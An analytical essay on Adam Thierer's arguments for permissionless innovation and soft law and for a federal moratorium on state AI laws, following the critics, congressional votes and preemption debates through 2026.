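| Highly probable | Highly improbable |
| Tangible (physical) | Intangible (psychic) |
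| Immediate | Distant, or on an unclear timeline |
| Irreversible | Reversible |
| Catastrophic | Mundane or trivial |

Thierer cited the controls on uranium and bazookas as justified. He also thought human cloning and genetic experiments deserved unusual care because they might alter human nature. For most other technologies, he wanted regulators to compare a rule's costs and benefits and to try education or voluntary measures first.

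A Mercatus colleague applied the test to commercial drones in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*. Drones flying just above airport runways might need rules, because a collision could cause immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm. Most other uses carry no such risk, so the Federal Aviation Administration's near-total ban on commercial drones did more harm than good. The test works well here because it leads to a rule for a dangerous place without banning drones.

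Thierer's test for when precaution makes sense works less well for disasters that are unlikely but ruinous. A standard cost-benefit calculation multiplies the probability of an accident by the damage it would do. A technology with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people therefore has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, ten times that of a product certain to kill ten people a year. Yet because its harm is "highly improbable", the test places it among the cases where precaution generally doesn't make sense. The cost-benefit analysis that Thierer also recommended would count those 100 deaths, so his two methods can give opposite answers. Trial and error is also a poor guide to such risks, because people have to survive an error to learn from it.

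Thierer's examples suggest that he cared more about severity than probability. Most bazooka owners would probably never kill anyone, but he still accepted controls on bazookas. The sentence introducing the list in his book names the other four qualities but not probability. If probability is only one consideration among several, the test can cover rare disasters but gives regulators much less definite guidance.

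Elsewhere in the book, Thierer also asked policymakers for "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm" before they restrict a new technology, but that evidence may exist only after people have been hurt. A slow harm, such as a disease that appears decades after exposure, would also fail the requirement that harm be immediate.

### The critics

Konschuh (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation or Precautionary Principle*, responded to a paper on 3D printing by Thierer and Adam Marcus. Most American gun laws covered sales and distribution, so people could legally print a gun at home for their own use. Konschuh, a staff member of the law journal that had published the paper, argued that waiting for harm before regulating could be disastrous because legislatures take so long to act, and that a major tragedy might then lead to the rules Thierer wanted to avoid.

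Taylor Dotson, who studies technology and society, had already criticized the first edition more broadly. In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, Dotson (2015) objected that Thierer had targeted an extreme version of the precautionary principle. Some supporters of the principle ask only that governments not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to do nothing. Dotson also thought Thierer had misread Wildavsky, who wanted people to learn from errors but also to keep them few and small, and to make reasonable efforts to avoid foreseeable harms. On that reading, Wildavsky's book supports cautious testing as much as it supports Thierer's default.

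Dotson's most original objection was to Thierer's claim that humans usually adapt to disruptive inventions. Workers who lose their jobs to automation, or who sort toxic electronic waste in poor countries, would not describe themselves as creatively adapting, Dotson replied. He argued that regulation is often the only way such people can influence a technology, so removing it produces "innovation without representation". The criticism is fair, because Thierer's "we" combines those who gain with those who lose. But regulation does not always represent those who lose, because established companies also lobby for it, as Thierer had pointed out since his telephone papers.

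In *Governing Philosophies in Technology Policy*, Rosner and Bakir (2021) criticized the language of the debate, arguing that American and British policymakers were treating caution as hostility to technology. According to Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, they noted that the European Union's draft AI law would ban certain systems but leave many others to voluntary codes of conduct. They concluded that governments did not have to choose between innovation and regulation.

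### Thierer's replies

Thierer answered his critics in several talks and posts, and conceded some points each time. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he denied that his rule meant anarchy and said that most people who used the phrase meant something like "don't rush to regulate". He also accepted that the precautionary principle had many versions, which concedes much of Dotson's complaint about the extreme version. He added that neither side had an agreed definition of technological harm.

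In *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019), he argued that caution can also harm people. Opposition to genetically modified crops had delayed Golden Rice, which scientists had engineered to help prevent vitamin A deficiency. He also cited Japan's decision to give up nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Golden Rice is the better example, because Japan acted after a real disaster and its decision therefore also fits Konschuh's warning that an accident can lead to very strict rules.

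In the same post, Thierer limited his five-part test to outright bans. He found systems of prior approval "somewhat easier to justify" and wrote that large aircraft and medicines "obviously deserve greater scrutiny". This was a change of emphasis from 2016, when he had presented the FDA's approval process mainly as an obstacle. This position also partly answers the objection about rare disasters, since regulators license aircraft even though crashes are uncommon. He still held that existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival, were "far rarer than some suggest", but he did not offer a way to estimate how rare they were.

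### Artificial intelligence and soft law

Thierer first took up AI as one more technology that some people wanted to regulate early. Ryan Calo, a law professor, proposed a federal robotics commission in a paper for the Brookings Institution. Thierer opposed the idea in *Problems with Precautionary Principle-Minded Tech Regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission*. He did not want an agency devoted to a single technology, and preferred to rely on contracts, property rights, product liability and social pressure.

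In 2016, while the White House was studying artificial intelligence, Thierer submitted a public comment called *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, a 2017 research paper he co-wrote, noted that fears about jobs, inequality and physical harm had led to calls for precautionary rules. It recommended "prudence, patience" and permissionless innovation instead, and repeated the book's condition that a compelling case of serious harm could justify an exception.

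They tied this advice to the "nascent stage" of AI development. In 2017 the public had no chatbots that could write essays or working software. They reasoned that early rules might block uses nobody had yet thought of, an argument that weakens as a technology matures and its risks become easier to study. In his 2019 post Thierer wrote that it would be imprudent to ban all new AI because of a possible "Terminator scenario". But officials could test or license particular systems instead of banning them all, as they do with the aircraft he mentioned in the same post.

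His practical alternative was soft law, meaning guidance, standards and agreed practices that shape conduct without being legally binding. By 2017 he was writing a long study of it with Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank. A law review article followed in 2018. They started from the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than legislatures can write rules. Thierer concluded that "all roads lead back to soft law solutions".

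In a typical case of soft law, a federal agency invites companies, campaigners and experts to agree on good practice, then publishes the result. Thierer found that the Obama administration had used soft law for technologies including driverless cars, drones, facial recognition and AI. Officials can revise a guideline much faster than a statute, and companies can depart from it if they find a better method. Some guidelines have indirect legal force, because the FTC can act against a company that publicly promises to follow them and then breaks its word. A company that makes no promise avoids that risk. Thierer acknowledged that people on both sides of the debate worried about whether soft law was transparent, accountable and enforceable.

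Thierer also used soft law to answer supporters of "responsible innovation", who want developers to consider ethics and safety before release. In *Are Permissionless Innovation and Responsible Innovation Compatible* (2017), he argued that companies could build in such values under a permissive legal default, provided the government did not turn them into formal regulations. A journal article, *The innovation governance dilemma* (2020), partly supported him, finding that the two approaches had more similarities than differences. Supporters of the two approaches still disagree about how to handle a company that declines to take part. Thierer would leave it to customers, insurers, the courts and public criticism. The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law* describes him as rejecting the "Goldilocks myth" that officials can design "just right" rules in advance.

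His position on AI was much the same near the end of his time at Mercatus. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (May 2022), he described the main choice as whether the law should start closer to a red light or a green one, though he allowed for many mixed approaches in between. He developed more specific AI proposals only after moving to R Street.

### *Evasive Entrepreneurs*

Permissionless innovation was advice to governments about which rules to adopt. In *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (2020), Thierer considered what innovators do when governments keep the old rules. He defined evasive entrepreneurs as innovators who "don't always conform to social or legal norms". He argued that society should accept some of this behaviour, and often embrace it, because it produces growth and makes government more accountable.

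His earlier book had described part of the mechanism. Ride-sharing companies such as Uber offered a service that taxi commissions tried to stop. Once many people use such a service, officials who ban it must answer to those customers, and a rule that survived through obscurity becomes a public issue. Innovators can also move to places with friendlier laws, which Thierer called "global innovation arbitrage". Governments that want to keep them have a reason to reform.

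The rule-of-law objection is that a company should not decide for itself which laws are out of date. Citizens can expect the law to treat them equally only if it binds people who dislike it. Evasion also penalises competitors who comply, such as a taxi driver who has paid for a licence. A rule that looks obsolete to a newcomer may still protect someone. In 2015, Dotson gave the example of Airbnb, the home-rental service, whose critics said that informal rentals escaped the hotel taxes that pay for safety inspections.

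The objection is weaker against small acts of evasion that put few people at risk. The Reason article describes a father who worked with volunteers to make a cheap 3D-printed hand for his son, who was born without fingers, when the only prosthesis on offer cost $30,000. The objection is stronger against a well-funded company that breaks licensing laws in many cities, because it can treat fines as a business expense.

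Thierer's early work also contains a reason not to rely on evasion. In the 1990s he complained that telephone law left regulators too much discretion, and evasion succeeds only where officials use their discretion not to enforce the law. An expiry date, which he had wanted for the network-sharing rules, does not depend on that discretion because it ends a rule for every company at once, including those that obeyed it.

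## AI policy at the R Street Institute, 2022–2026

Thierer moved from Mercatus to the R Street Institute in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. R Street is a Washington think tank that journalists describe as conservative, libertarian or centre-right. It says its technology programme works against regulation that stifles "free speech, individual liberty, and economic progress". Thierer is a resident senior fellow there and a visiting senior fellow at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. He has also written for the Civitas Institute at the University of Texas at Austin.

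He also served on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's AI commission, as he told Congress's Joint Economic Committee (Thierer, 2024). The commission published its report in March 2023. Two years later the Chamber, a business lobby, backed a version of a moratorium on state AI laws, the idea for which Thierer is now best known in Washington.

### Licences and limits on computing power

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Thierer responded in *On Pausing AI* (2023) by recommending a discussion between Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two AI scientists who opposed the pause. He stressed their point that governments would need to deal with risks from particular applications, but that stopping work on the underlying technology would be a serious mistake.

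He published two R Street studies that spring, *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* and *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*. He later cited the first in *Thierer Testimony* (2024) to support his account of how officials in the 1990s let digital technologies be "born free" and dealt with problems as they came up. He has cited the second on remedies that already apply to AI, such as civil rights law, product recalls and lawsuits.

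Thierer opposes licensing because he believes inventors should not need officials' approval, as he argued in *Permissionless Innovation*, and because small companies can least afford the paperwork. He opposes limits on computing power because of a rule he set out for Congress in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), that governments should regulate the "outputs and outcomes" of AI systems and not their inputs. Computing power is an input, and a cap on it restricts every developer of a large model, including those whose models never hurt anyone. But supporters of such caps worry about models that could do enormous damage the first time someone misuses them, and a rule about outcomes would come too late to prevent that damage.

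Thierer accepts that the most advanced models, known as frontier models, raise safety and national security issues. In September 2025 he proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its new Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee those issues, and said Congress could give them more authority and money. One of his reasons for excluding the states was that federal officials have classified intelligence that may be relevant to AI safety.

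### The 2024 proposal

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad AI law, which required risk assessments and disclosure for AI used in areas such as hiring, healthcare and housing. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it while warning that it would create "a complex compliance regime". California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September.

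Thierer responded to these bills the same month in the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. He asked Congress to temporarily block any new general-purpose AI regulator, new licensing schemes, "open-ended algorithmic liability", and state and local rules that interfered with a national market. Existing laws, such as those on civil rights, consumer protection and intellectual property, would still apply. He hoped the pause would give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and officials time to test predictions about AI before writing rules. He did not say how many years the pause should last.

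The proposal restricted the federal government as well as the states. Thierer wrote that preemption would need exceptions for education, insurance and law enforcement, and that "for better or worse" some subjects had to stay with state and local governments. He suggested that states agree on common light rules among themselves if a national framework proved unworkable.

His main model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that discriminated against electronic commerce. The ban originally ran for three years, according to the R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*, a press report on his later testimony. His other model was a 2004 law that held back federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight.

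The tax law fits one part of his argument well, because it targeted taxes that singled out the internet, just as he wanted to target laws that single out AI. But a moratorium on safety rules may leave people exposed to injuries that a state would have prevented, whereas a tax moratorium costs the state revenue. The two laws are also poor evidence that a learning period ends when the learning is done, since Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016 and the spaceflight restriction will have lasted 24 years if it expires in 2028 as scheduled.

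In April 2025 comments to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Thierer wrote that Congress should ideally preempt state barriers to AI comprehensively. He doubted that members could agree on the contents of a federal framework, so he proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation as an alternative. He wrote that it should, at a minimum, stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models. He also wanted it to cover AI discrimination laws like Colorado's. Such bills differed in how they defined terms such as "high-risk" and "consequential decisions".

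Much of his case rested on the number of bills. He counted more than 700 federal and state proposals in May 2024, over 900 by the end of March 2025 and over 1,000 by May. Most introduced bills never become law, and many of these had little to do with building AI systems. In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, the journalist Gideon Lichfield (2025) reviewed a database of state AI bills and laws and found that most restricted how people use AI. New Hampshire and Alabama, for instance, had banned AI-generated deepfakes in political campaigns. Lichfield compared such laws to speed limits, which don't control what cars Ford builds.

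### The House bill and the Senate vote

House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Section 43201, reproduced in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium on 14 May 2025. A budget bill needs only 51 votes in the Senate, not the 60 most legislation needs to overcome a filibuster, but the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions whose budgetary effect is merely incidental.

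On 21 May, the day before the full House voted, Thierer told one of the committee's subcommittees that American developers risked being squeezed between European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state mandates. In his written statement, *Adam Thierer Testimony*, he asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing "hundreds of different regulatory definitions". He called the moratorium a smart solution and urged Congress to enact it.

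The House text restricted states more than Thierer's 2024 proposal did, and it left out his limits on the federal government. Frazier and Thierer (2025) listed its exceptions in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, and these did not include education, insurance or law enforcement. States could still enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI and comparable non-AI systems the same way. Lichfield supported a "narrow, Thierer-type" moratorium on rules for developers and opposed the House version as far too broad. Thierer's own position was somewhat broader than that label suggests, since he endorsed the House version and had already asked for a moratorium on laws like Colorado's, which also bound employers and landlords who used AI.

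Thierer proposed a moratorium a year before the House passed one. Lichfield and a news report on the vote, the R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, both credit him with proposing the idea first. Six weeks before the committee approved the moratorium's text, he sent his proposal to one of its working groups. It is reasonable to infer that the drafters took the idea from him, but these dates don't prove it, and other supporters, including venture capital firms, were asking for federal preemption at the same time. His May testimony cannot have shaped the committee's text, which members had approved a week earlier.

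In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision to satisfy the Byrd rule, so that states that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million in broadband funding. A five-year compromise also failed to win support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) recounts.

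### The objections

Conservatives and libertarians supplied much of the opposition. Seventeen Republican governors objected, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general asked Congress to leave the states free to act. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted Congress to pass federal laws on privacy and children's online safety before it stopped the states from writing their own. Her state had passed the first law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. A Fox News article warned that the ban might apply to laws in at least 12 states that require age checks or parental consent for social media, because a recommendation feed could count as an automated decision system.

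Jason Pye, the founder of a libertarian policy group, accepted that state rules impose costs on business and that the country needed a framework. But he argued in RealClearMarkets' *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* (2025) that Congress was not working on one, so preemption would restrict the only legislatures that were acting. He also accused Cruz of the kind of federal coercion Cruz had condemned when the Obama administration used grants to promote school standards. NYU CSMaP's *A Dangerous Plan to Win the AI Race Is Circulating* also criticised the lack of a federal law, but agreed that regulation should not be left to the states alone. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a rebuttal to Frazier and Thierer on the New York State Senate's website, argued that they exaggerated the costs of regulation and minimised the costs of having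 none.

Frazier and Thierer replied that existing law would still apply and that states could pass new laws as long as they were technology-neutral. They suggested that a state could strengthen its discrimination rules for all automated lending decisions instead of banning only AI-driven discrimination in lending. But technology-neutral laws would have been hard to distinguish from banned ones. The House bill defined an automated decision system broadly enough to include ordinary statistical scoring, so even the lending law they suggested might have fallen under the ban. Just Security also published a warning that states might be unable to adapt even general doctrines such as negligence to AI.

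They answered the charge that Congress offered nothing in place of state law by arguing that it had offered nothing in the 1990s either. When Congress preempted state rules in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act, they wrote, it left the field "mostly free to develop". That fairly describes the tax law but not telephones, where the 1996 Act led to the detailed federal rules on network sharing that Thierer spent years attacking. They also cited medicines and medical devices, where Congress preempts state safety requirements but has a federal agency set its own. Critics of the moratorium were asking for the same arrangement for AI.

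A ten-year ban on state AI laws would have been at least as likely to discourage Congress from legislating as to force it to. Companies want a federal law largely because they dislike complying with many state ones, and the ban would have removed that reason to ask for it. An article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argued instead that state laws give Congress an excuse to do nothing, so removing them would force it to legislate.

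Some critics questioned how much a moratorium would teach anyone. Lichfield thought that letting 50 states try different rules would produce better evidence. Colorado offers some support for this view, because its legislature corrected its own mistake by delaying its AI law in 2025 and replacing it in May 2026 with a lighter one based on giving notice. But the state was facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI at the time, and Thierer could reply that developers had spent two years preparing for rules that kept changing. Some Democratic governors also shared his concerns. Polis endorsed the moratorium, and Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Kathy Hochul of New York publicly worried about each state setting its own rules.

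### Federalism in 1999 and 2025

On 28 June 2025, three days before the Senate vote, Thierer published the essay *The AI Regulatory Moratorium and the Proper Understanding of American Federalism*. He cited it that September in a statement to a House Judiciary subcommittee, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), where he said the founders gave Congress power over interstate commerce so that it could remove barriers the states might otherwise erect. He argued that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". If a company must follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, other states can no longer experiment with lighter ones.

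Thierer had held the same view of the Commerce Clause in 1999, when he wanted Congress to stop states from discriminating against outside businesses. That September, he also proposed preempting local broadband rules. He had thus made an exception to his usual defense of the states a quarter of a century earlier, which weakens the case that he changed sides for the AI industry.

His test has become much looser, however. The ban on discrimination he proposed in 1999 would not have covered Colorado's law, which applied to Colorado companies as well as outsiders. By 2025 he was relying on a doctrine under which a state law may be unconstitutional if its burden on interstate commerce substantially outweighs its local benefits. Many ordinary state laws have some effect in other states, and the Supreme Court had recently been reluctant to strike them down. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023),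 it upheld California's rules on how farmers house pigs, although most of the pork came from other states. Thierer told the subcommittee that Congress should not wait for the courts.

He also changed his position on what counts as commerce. In January 1999 he wanted to confine the word to trade across state lines and exclude production. In 2025 he proposed that federal law control how companies develop AI, while states police harmful uses within their borders. Developing a model looks more like production than trade, so under his older definition Congress would have had a weak claim to regulate it. His best answer is that a company trains a model once and then offers it everywhere, which lets one state set the terms for customers in all the others. That is a practical argument for national rules, and a strong one for frontier models, but it is close to the reasoning that gave Congress the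 broad powers he objected to in 1999.

His September plan was narrower than the ban he had supported in May. Congress would preempt state rules on frontier models and state requirements for AI audits or impact assessments aimed at bias. A standing federal working group would coordinate other state rules, for example by agreeing on common definitions for child-safety laws. The plan also named a federal body to oversee frontier models, which partly answers the complaint about a missing replacement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress rarely preempts an entire policy area and usually shares it with the states, and Thierer's revised plan is much closer to that pattern.

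### Preemption after the Senate vote

Supporters tried again that autumn. A House Republican leader suggested adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). The Institute for Law & AI judged that unlikely to succeed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump acted without Congress, signing an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money.

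In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules could implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that neither the president nor an agency can cancel state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

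The main bill in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not preempt general laws, protections for minors, or rules for businesses and people who use AI. This is roughly the line between development and use that Thierer had recommended, although he wanted broader preemption. By late November 2026, Congress had still not passed any preemption law.

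Thierer's support for preemption was conditional. In June 2026 the press reported that the White House might offer preemption in exchange for technology companies' support for several online safety bills. He and his colleague Josh Withrow opposed the deal in the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026). One of the bills would make app stores verify every user's age, a requirement Thierer had opposed for social networks since 2008. They also expected the preemption to leave existing state laws in force and add federal rules on top.

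The same month, Thierer criticised the Trump administration's treatment of the AI company Anthropic, though he had praised the administration's AI policy a year earlier. He said the administration's priority seemed to have become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic", in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reports that he and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another free-market group, objected to the escalating intervention even though they expected some readers to dislike Anthropic's support for regulation.

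### The Sanders bills and the 2026 midterms

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed much stronger measures than Thierer had faced in the states. In June 2026, Thierer attacked Sanders's plan for a public fund that would give the government significant control over AI companies in R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

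Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman called this "authoritarian thinking" in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They pointed to a projected $10.3 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. They also said Sanders's programme contradicted itself, because a pause would shrink the profits his fund was meant to share out, and suggested that his real aim might be control. But someone can consistently want to ban the systems he thinks most dangerous and tax the rest. The investment figure shows that a pause would be expensive. Whether it would be worth the expense depends on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe, and Thierer's own 2016 test allows precaution against that kind of harm.

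Thierer contributed to R Street's post-election article *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), but the view it gives on jobs is Thielman's. Thielman saw no clear evidence that AI was affecting the labour market and wanted states to loosen occupational licensing before Congress paid for new programmes.

The day after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Thierer wrote that he expected the new majority to prefer investigations and subpoenas to a comprehensive AI law, leaving the states to keep adding rules on chatbots, deepfakes, algorithmic pricing and robots. He predicted tighter local restrictions on data centres. He thought the burden would fall hardest on small companies and wrote that the fate of open-source AI "now also hangs in the balance". In 2024, developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, had been among the groups he meant to protect.

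Two weeks later, Trahan published a plan for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state AI laws but leave more protective ones in place, Broadband Breakfast reports. Thierer had wanted preemption to remove the strictest state laws, which Trahan's plan would keep.
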